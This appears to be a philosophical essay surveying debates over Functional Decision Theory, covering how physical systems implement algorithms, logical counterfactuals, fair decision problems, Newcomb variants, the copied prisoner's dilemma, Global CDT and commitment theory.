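The philosopher David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, developed an account of when a physical system implements a computation. He was replying to Hilary Putnam, who had argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. For example, suppose a rock passes through seven different physical states between 12:00 and 12:07. If we call the odd-numbered states A and the even-numbered ones B, the rock has gone through the sequence ABABABA, like a machine that alternates between two states.

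Chalmers objects that the rock merely happened to go through that sequence. To implement the machine, it would have to move to a B state whenever it was in an A state, even if its surroundings had been different. It would also have to obey the machine's rules for any states that didn't come up on this occasion. But Chalmers shows that these conditions are too weak by themselves, because any object containing a reliable clock and a dial can meet them for every automaton that takes no input. He therefore also requires the separate parts of a computation to correspond to separate parts of the physical system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains.

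This account handles the economy much better than the calculators. An economy whose ups and downs happened to match the steps of your reasoning would be running your algorithm only if it were also disposed, part by part, to respond as you would to every situation the algorithm covers, and there is no reason to think any economy is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on accounts of this family everything still performs at least some computation. That isn't a problem for FDT as long as very few things perform yours. But the account doesn't tell us how to read a minus sign, so we still need Armstrong's relabelling for the calculators.

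A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Bentham's Bulldog's 2026 post proposed a different test, under which two systems run the same algorithm if knowing one's output helps you work out the other's. The commenter applied it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. You are in a red room and your twin is in a blue one. You run on the programming language C, and your twin runs on a language that is identical except that upper-case and lower-case letters are swapped. You can prove that swapping the colours throughout the computation leaves it valid, and that translating between the two languages never changes what a program does. If you assume that your algorithm outputs "cooperate", it follows that your twin cooperates too. If you assume that you betray your twin, it follows that your twin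 betrays you. Since your choices match either way, you should cooperate.

The calculators pass this test, at least when the sum is hard enough that knowing the first answer saves you work. The economy fails it unless someone can prove something about the economy from your choice of boxes. The test also excludes the inborn trait, provided you allow only deduction and not statistical inference. Its weakness is that it can't be applied to a twin who is merely similar to you, or to most real predictors, which are also only similar, because there is then no proof to find.

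Demski replied more generally that anyone who thinks a creature's suffering depends on what its brain computes already needs there to be a fact about which computations physical things perform. This gives many philosophers of mind a reason to want the problem solved, but doesn't solve it. Demski agreed with MacAskill that a satisfying account should not imply that the same object runs very many algorithms at once.

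### What if the sum came out differently?

Even if we knew exactly which systems run your algorithm, FDT would still depend on logical counterfactuals, such as what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. When MacAskill tries to imagine the closest world where the sum is different, he imagines one with radically different laws of nature, because our laws rely on mathematics. The world he imagines has no atoms, electrons or anything of value, so imagining it doesn't help an agent choose between boxes.

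Schwarz had set out the technical difficulties the year before in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Mathematicians often suppose something false in order to refute it, and they accept whatever follows from the supposition. Everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so reasoning that way about FDT's output would lead us to conclude that if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty, but also that it would contain a million dollars and a round square.

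To avoid this, the agent has to suppose the falsehood while remaining certain of elementary arithmetic. Its beliefs then stop being proper probabilities, which is another of MacAskill's objections. This undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that they can adapt a theorem by James Joyce. The theorem derives CDT's way of calculating expected utility from simpler constraints on preference, but it assumes that an agent's probabilities stay coherent when it supposes something.

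Schwarz also asks whether, if FDT's output in Newcomb's problem were different, its output in some unrelated problem would change too. If so, an agent following FDT might have to do one thing today because of the benefits of doing something else in another situation. Schwarz doesn't see why FDT needs impossible suppositions. An agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that one-boxes in this problem, which might be true or false.

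Demski said the difficulty would seem damning if any other approach could avoid it, but argued that none can. MIRI had made some progress with logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. This largely addresses the worry about incoherent probabilities, but so far it yields a decision theory closer to EDT than to FDT.

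Demski mainly argued that CDT relies on a similar assumption. CDT takes the causal structure of a problem as given, just as FDT takes the logical structure as given, and it isn't obvious which is harder to learn. A robot playing against an exact copy of itself might find it easier to discover that it controls the copy's moves than that they run on separate computers. Demski also argued that physics is mathematics, so using CDT to work out what would happen if you moved your hand also means considering a world where some mathematical fact is different.

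Someone replied that physicists can describe a system by its state at each moment and the rules for how that state changes. The question of what would happen if the state suddenly became different then has a definite answer, even if that change would break a physical law. Demski accepted this and withdrew the argument based on physics, but kept the comparison with learning causal structure. Schwarz had already denied that CDT involves anything impossible. A follower of CDT who considers one-boxing is simply considering a scenario in which the agent's decision function outputs "one-box". CDT does need an account of how we learn what causes what, but scientists have working methods for finding this out, and FDT has nothing comparable for logical dependence.

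FDT does have some small formal models. In modal UDT, the one Demski finds most interesting, an act counts as possible if the agent cannot prove that it won't take it. The agent is deterministic and will do only one thing, but because it can't prove everything about itself, it still has several well-defined possibilities to compare. This shows that an agent can reason about what it won't do without contradicting itself. But the model applies only to problems already written in a formal language, and it doesn't use the dependency graphs that Yudkowsky and Soares use. Demski also suggested treating logical counterfactuals as subjective, much as Bayesians treat prior probabilities, but admitted that adding more indeterminacy is still a drawback.

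### Does FDT give any verdicts?

In June 2026, Bentham's Bulldog concluded from these problems that FDT gives almost no verdicts. A predictor's model of you is presumably not identical to your algorithm, so you have to ask whether the model's output would also change in the impossible world where your algorithm gives a different output. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is clearly no fact about this, and that FDT therefore gives no verdict even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

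The obvious repair is to ask what you would expect if you learned that your algorithm outputs "one-box". But in the inborn-trait case you would expect to have the trait, so you would one-box, and in the smoking lesion case you would refrain from smoking. This makes the theory an updateless form of EDT. You could count only what you would learn about other algorithms, which would exclude the lesion because it isn't an algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog answers with a case in which the lesion is harmless, but an algorithm checks whether you have it and, if you do, damages your health and makes you more likely to smoke. Under this version of the theory, you would again refrain from smoking.

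These arguments work well against the two repairs. But the claim that FDT gives no verdicts is too strong, because Bentham's Bulldog makes an exception for algorithms whose outputs match perfectly, which covers a predictor who simulates you exactly. The same post also attacks FDT for recommending that you burn to death in Bomb, which would be unfair if FDT never recommended anything. The two complaints are compatible only as alternatives, with FDT giving either no verdict or a terrible one.

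A few days later, the defender of FDT who had recast Bomb as a ransomware case offered a version that tries to do without logical counterfactuals. A follower of this "pragmatic FDT" decides in four steps:

1. Work out what CDT recommends and how much utility to expect from it.
2. Look for processes in the world that are probably the same as your own decision process, up to relabelling.
3. For each one, find the rule for responding to inputs that would be best if adopting it also fixed how that process responds, and weight the result by the probability that the match is real.
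4. Adopt the best such rule if it beats CDT's recommendation. Otherwise do what CDT recommends.

In symbols, if f is your rule and φ is the relabelling, you assume that the matching process follows φ∘f∘φ⁻¹, which is your rule translated into the other system's labels. The match needs to cover only the part of your behaviour that matters to the decision. You can find matches with methods that programmers and scientists already use. You might know that two machines run the same code, or you might test two programs on many inputs, looking for one on which they disagree. If someone claims to be a predictor, you can run randomised trials to check whether she is tracking people's decisions or just a trait correlated with them.

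Under this version, an agent one-boxes against a simulator, cooperates with a copy, smokes in the lesion case and two-boxes against a predictor who goes by nationality or a gene. The agent ignores the economy because nobody has found a match there that an agent could use. The recommended choice changes more than once as predictors improve. An agent usually two-boxes against a shrewd human judge of character and one-boxes against a true simulator, but an agent clever enough to tell whether it is inside the simulation one-boxes there and two-boxes in reality.

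Pragmatic FDT defines when two processes are the same and when a match should affect an agent's decision. The randomised trials are its most useful addition, because they give a practical way to tell a prediction that depends on the agent's decision from one that is only correlated with it, even when the predictor's model of the agent is imperfect. But Pragmatic FDT gives up the idea that each problem has one right answer for everybody. Two agents facing the same boxes may rightly choose differently because one is better at finding matches, and an agent that finds none follows CDT. The theory also has no general account of what would be true if an algorithm's output were different, only a rule for proceeding as if the agent could set that output. Its author admits that this rule can fail, for example against a predictor who rewards the agent for choosing its second-best option.

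## Judging acts or judging ways of deciding

Defenders of FDT mostly defend it by pointing to its results. Its followers usually leave Newcomb's problem with a million dollars and get out of the desert alive. In a passage that MacAskill quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares add that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. They think it would be strange if you had to hide textbooks on the correct theory from the people you love, in case they believed it and did worse. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* answers this argument with distinctions from moral philosophy.

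### What is being judged

An "evaluative focal point" is whatever a theory evaluates, usually acts, but it can also be characters, motives, dispositions or sets of rules. A theory can evaluate these directly or indirectly. For example, the philosopher Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism evaluates sets of rules directly, by their consequences, and acts indirectly, by whether they conform to the best rules, so on his view the right act is not always the one with the best consequences.

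MacAskill also distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure, using chess as an example. Checkmate determines who wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows rules like "don't get your queen out too early". Similarly, a utilitarian may do more good by almost never lying than by calculating the effects of each lie.

MacAskill could not tell which of these things FDT is meant to judge, because Yudkowsky and Soares measure success in several ways:

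- how much utility agents who follow FDT get out of life;
- how much an agent would get on average if it faced the same dilemma repeatedly;
- how much an agent gets "in expectation", without saying at what point;
- how well an agent does in "fair" problems;
- how well an agent would do in possible worlds other than its own.

Most often, they seem to want the theory that would bring an agent the most utility over its lifetime if the agent followed it, which is a test of decision procedures. MacAskill objects that CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness for acts, so FDT is "not playing the same game" and it is odd to compare them as rivals. This objection seems too quick, because an indirect theory of acts, such as Hooker's rule consequentialism, is still a theory of acts, and FDT requires the agent in front of the boxes to do something that CDT forbids. A commenter under the essay stated FDT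 in this indirect form, writing that the right act is the one that would be taken by the agent CDT would have you build.

MacAskill's other objections are harder to answer. He argues that the best procedure to run depends on what the world is like. If his child might have a gene that causes cancer, as in the smoking lesion problem, he would hope that she followed EDT. If he knew whether she had the gene but she didn't know, he would hope that she followed CDT. One commenter objected that once she is born, her decision theory can't affect whether she has the gene. That is true, but Yudkowsky and Soares had asked what would be good news about a daughter, and choosing by good news is EDT's method, not theirs.

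MacAskill adds that no human could run any of these theories from moment to moment, and that the best procedure for a real person is a collection of rough rules that resembles none of them. Demski replies that we can judge something narrower, the output of an algorithm given certain inputs. We can then ask which response to Bomb would be best without asking whether a brain could constantly do the calculations.

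### More utility by whose count?

MacAskill also objects that appealing to "more utility" begs the question, because the dispute is about how to calculate expected utility, and followers of CDT say that two-boxing has the higher expected utility.

Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point with the smoking lesion, where people who refrain end up healthier on average. Suppose 90 per cent of smokers have the lesion and 10 per cent of refrainers do. With the payoffs given earlier, smokers average $109,000 and refrainers $892,000. If the right theory is the one whose followers end up richest, this case favours EDT.

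A defender of FDT can answer that this comparison is misleading, because smoking didn't give anyone the lesion. If we assigned theories to people at random, those who smoked would be $1,000 better off. One-boxers would also do better by this test in Newcomb's problem, as long as we assigned the theories before the predictor made her guess. This is a sensible way to compare theories, and FDT does well by it. But it measures the effect of installing a theory in an agent, which is how a follower of CDT would choose a theory for somebody else. It doesn't settle what the agent should do once the boxes are full.

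### Which problems are fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory does best in every problem. If a predictor rewarded only agents who always pick the alphabetically first option, "alphabetical decision theory" would do best. They limit their claim to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They couldn't construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses, but they couldn't define fairness formally either. One difficulty is a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a certain copy of an FDT agent. The game's rule refers only to acts, yet the FDT agent always loses.

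MacAskill considers it weak to argue that FDT does best in a class of problems that nobody can define or show to be important. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks what "depends" means in the definition of a fair problem. A follower of CDT will say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is already in box B, which the agent can't control, so the problem isn't fair. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, but considers that reading "tailored to FDT".

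MacAskill says that in a world that burns followers of FDT, he would hope his child followed any other theory. A commenter called this world "silly and unfair", and it is unfair by the paper's definition, because the executioners punish people for the theory they follow, not for what they do. That is a good reply if the question is which theory is correct, but not if it is which procedure will serve an agent best, because the agent has to live in whatever world it is in. Bentham's Bulldog gives a milder example from the actual world, where academic philosophers will think you are silly if you adopt FDT.

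In Schwarz's Procreation case, you are deciding whether to have a child, and you know that having one would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. You would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't exist, so FDT recommends having the child. Followers of CDT stay childless and have much better lives.

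In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn called the case unfair because it stipulates that the father follows FDT, so only an FDT follower's choice is tied to the father's. The blogger omnizoid answered that followers of FDT could do better by following CDT. Heighn replied that the only choice in the case was whether to have a child, so following CDT wasn't an option. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid maintained that being rational can be a disadvantage if the world is rigged against rational people.

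Heighn is right that the case is lopsided, and in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* repairs it by supposing that your father followed whatever theory you follow. Followers of FDT now have children and exist, while followers of CDT mostly don't exist. Suppose that a happy life is worth 10, a miserable life 1 and never existing 0, and that fathers choose as their children would 99 per cent of the time. In advance, following FDT is then worth 0.99 and following CDT 0.1. But among the people who exist and have to decide, every follower of FDT gets 1 and every follower of CDT gets 10. FDT does better only if we count people who were never born, so even the repaired case depends on judging by the prior, as Bomb does.

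**A predictor who pays two-boxers.** Bentham's Bulldog imagines a predictor who gives you a million dollars if you would two-box in Newcomb's problem, and nothing if you would one-box. Yudkowsky and Soares had already called such cases unfair, because the payment depends on what you would do in a different problem. Bentham's Bulldog thinks Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way, since it too ties your money to your views about a decision problem. But in Newcomb's problem you can get the million by choosing differently in the problem you are facing, at least if FDT is right about what your choice affects, while nothing you do in front of this predictor will help.

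*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, argues that unfair cases don't matter because every problem that rigs the payoffs against one theory has a mirror image that rigs them in its favour. Its examples are "Newcomb's Revenge", a version of the case in which the predictor pays two-boxers, and the mirror image, "Newcomb's Apology". In both, the predictor simulates you and lets the simulation believe it faces the ordinary problem.

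| Problem | FDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Revenge (pays those who would two-box in Newcomb's problem) | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Apology (pays those who would one-box in Newcomb's problem) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If Revenge and Apology get equal weight, each theory earns $1,002,000 from the pair, so the two cases cancel out and FDT does better on the rest. Two predictors cancel out in the same way if one pays a million dollars simply for following CDT and the other pays a million for following FDT.

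The result depends on which problems we pair. *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory* pairs the ordinary Newcomb problem with one whose predictor pays two-boxers. A follower of CDT earns $1,002,000 across the two. An agent that one-boxes in the ordinary problem and two-boxes in the other earns $1,001,000, or $1,000 less. An FDT agent that knew it would face both problems would two-box in both and tie with CDT. The symmetry argument favours FDT only if Newcomb's problem counts as fair and needs no mirror image. Bentham's Bulldog denies that it is fair, as did a commenter on the July post, who argued that the predictor punishes people for picking the option that is most useful in their situation.

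Demski conceded that the FDT paper "dropped the ball" on fairness and proposed representing decision problems as one-player games. These games specify chance events and choices but not the player's decision theory, so we can't state an unfair problem in that form. Judging strategies by the prior gives "more utility" a precise meaning for every problem that fits the format. This answers the charge of vagueness but not the charge of begging the question, because it doesn't show that the prior is the right standard.

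MacAskill's example of the avocado and hummus sandwiches doesn't refute that standard, since the best policy in advance is to eat whichever you turn out to prefer. A commenter under the essay explained this in causal terms. Nobody is predicting your lunch, so how you are built affects only what you eat, and anyone designing you would want you to switch to hummus once you found you preferred it.

### Would a follower of CDT choose FDT?

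Demski's strongest reply is that the theories are not on an equal footing, even if each does best by its own standard. Suppose a follower of CDT could decide, before the predictor makes her guess, how a successor will choose. In many of the paper's problems it would prefer a successor that follows FDT, because building one causes the predictor to fill the box. Demski says the same of EDT. A follower of FDT would build another follower of FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar claim about fair problems, with the qualification "so far as we know".

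However, the successor that a CDT agent would build isn't quite an FDT agent. Suppose a CDT agent rewrites itself at noon. It wants its successor to one-box against a predictor who studies the successor that afternoon. But it wants the successor to two-box against a predictor who filled the boxes that morning, because rewriting can't change what is in them. An FDT agent would one-box against both. Defenders of FDT call the successor "son-of-CDT", and the July post describes it as only "a bit more like FDT".

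Even with this correction, followers of CDT would often pay to avoid deciding by CDT later. This is awkward for CDT but doesn't show that CDT is wrong about the later act. If a mind reader rewarded only agents who choose whichever option comes first alphabetically, followers of every theory would want to become such agents, but nobody would conclude that alphabetical order is a good reason to choose an option. A defender of FDT can reply that this case is unfair, but then needs to explain why a useful disposition makes the acts it produces rational only in fair problems.

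In another of Bentham's Bulldog's cases, everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9 per cent of the time will wake you only if he expects you to cut off your leg, for no benefit, thirty years after you wake. Before you fall asleep, it would clearly be useful to be disposed to do this. When the time comes, you have already been awake for decades, but on FDT you should still cut off your leg. It is much harder to believe that this act is rational than that the disposition was worth having.

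Heighn argues that asking what kind of agent to be is the same as asking what to do, because to do something you must have a decision procedure that does it. Heighn was answering omnizoid, who had written in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that nobody disputes that one-boxing types do better on average, but that decision theory is about what is rational. Heighn is right that you can't be a reliable one-boxer who takes both boxes, but it doesn't follow that the same reasons support the disposition and the act. The disposition is useful because the predictor responds to it, and by the time you act she has already responded.

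Demski closes this gap with a further premise, that the different levels should agree. An ideal way of deciding would carry out the best policy, and that policy would consist of the best acts. Many people find this natural. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class used EDT's reasoning. Instead, they argued that committing to one-boxing would make the million likely, and many agreed that this also supports one-boxing when both boxes are transparent. Schwarz finds the argument most convincing if you know in advance that you will face the problem.

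### Global CDT and the copied prisoner

MacAskill rejects Demski's premise but thinks the rationalist community is right to ask what sort of agent to be, a question academic decision theorists tend to neglect. His alternative is Global CDT, on which the right act is the one with the highest causal expected utility, and the same test applies to dispositions and anything else we might assess. In a prisoner's dilemma, betraying the other player may be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. Cooperators do well if the game repeats, if their record brings them more chances to cooperate, or if others can tell what they are like. MacAskill doesn't call this "rational irrationality", because it is the disposition to cooperate that is rational and the act of cooperating that is irrational.

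None of those advantages exists in a single game against an exact copy. In Schwarz's version, a prisoner called Twinky and her clone each have to confess or stay silent, and neither cares what happens to the other. Twinky's sentence depends on both choices:

| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 1 year | 10 years |
| Twinky confesses | 0 years | 5 years |

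According to CDT, Twinky should confess, because that saves her one year if the clone stays silent and five if the clone confesses. The clone reasons the same way, so they each serve five years. According to FDT, she should consider only the two outcomes in which they make the same choice, and stay silent to get one year instead of five. Schwarz originally called FDT's advice insane. He later withdrew the word for this case, but still thinks she should confess.

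Global CDT gives the same verdict on the act as CDT, but its verdict on the disposition depends on when we ask. Before the cloning, Twinky's disposition to stay silent would be copied, so having it would cause both prisoners to get one year. After the cloning, changing her own disposition doesn't change the clone's, so it would be better to be someone who confesses. Global CDT can therefore explain why it would have been good for Twinky to be disposed to stay silent from the start. It still can't recommend that she stay silent once she is in her cell, even though both prisoners would be better off if both did.

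Demski points out that Global CDT also lets us assess the output of an algorithm. If changing that output would change what every copy does, then the best output is "stay silent" in the prisoner's dilemma and "Left" in Bomb. FDT's verdicts would then be part of Global CDT, and the remaining disagreement would be over whether to act on them. MacAskill could reply that a prisoner cannot cause an algorithm to have a different output everywhere it runs.

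Schwarz would change what the prisoners want. If Twinky cared about her clone's sentence as much as her own, she would count the total years. Her silence would then cut the total from 10 to 2 if the clone stayed silent, and the total would be 10 either way if the clone confessed. Likewise, a proud person who would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer can follow CDT and refuse to pay. Schwarz thinks that CDT agents who care about others would do well in a world like ours. A defender of FDT objected that this is like redefining a winning position in chess because your program plays badly. The objection is fair if the aim is to solve the original problem, in which Twinky is selfish, but Schwarz wants to show that successful agents don't need FDT.

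### Keeping a commitment that no longer pays

One defender of FDT argued in 2020 that the theory is CDT applied to the choice of source code. Your source code causes predictors to treat you as they do, so FDT doesn't need causes that work backwards in time. A reader asked why anyone should care what CDT recommends if it recommends its own replacement. Another pointed out that whatever chooses your source code must already be running on some earlier code, which leads to a regress. The defender's account suits an engineer designing a robot better than a person in front of two boxes, who has no program left to choose. It also differs from the usual account of FDT, in which an agent never chooses its algorithm and only works out what that algorithm will output.

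Academic philosophers had argued for decades about whether a good disposition or plan can make an otherwise bad act rational. David Gauthier held that if it is rational to be disposed to cooperate with other cooperators, then it is rational to cooperate when the time comes, even if cheating would benefit you more. Edward McClennen defended "resolute choice", the view that it can be rational to carry out a plan even when a step no longer looks best on its own. Under Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, you should do what you would have bound yourself to do. Derek Parfit disagreed, arguing that if a robber threatens a man's family, the man might rationally take a drug that makes him irrational and therefore immune to threats, but what he then does is still irrational.

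A proposal from July 2026 combines Parfit's use of the word "rational" with FDT's behaviour. Its author suggests that LessWrong's theorists have been studying "commitment theory" rather than decision theory. On this proposal, you make one "great commitment" now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. You then pay the driver in the desert case, refuse to pay blackmailers and even burn in Bomb*, while agreeing that these acts are irrational when you do them.

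The author objects that Global CDT breaks this single idea into separate verdicts on rules, dispositions and characters, and fails in some unforeseen cases. Suppose Vaniver's bet depends on a distant digit of π instead of a coin, and you learn that you have lost. The digit could never have been different. Someone who had made the great commitment would pay, but a follower of CDT who knows the digit gives no weight to the case in which you would have won, even when assessing dispositions.

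But a follower of Global CDT who doesn't yet know the digit also has good reason to make the great commitment, because they can see that a general disposition to honour such bets would benefit them. The two views differ over what to do afterwards. On Global CDT, once keeping the commitment would only make you worse off, the right act is to break it if you can. It is also uncertain whether people can bind themselves so firmly. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* noted that someone who resolves to wash the dishes tomorrow still has to decide tomorrow whether to wash them. According to the July proposal, people can make the great commitment, but only experience could show whether anyone would keep it in front of a bomb.
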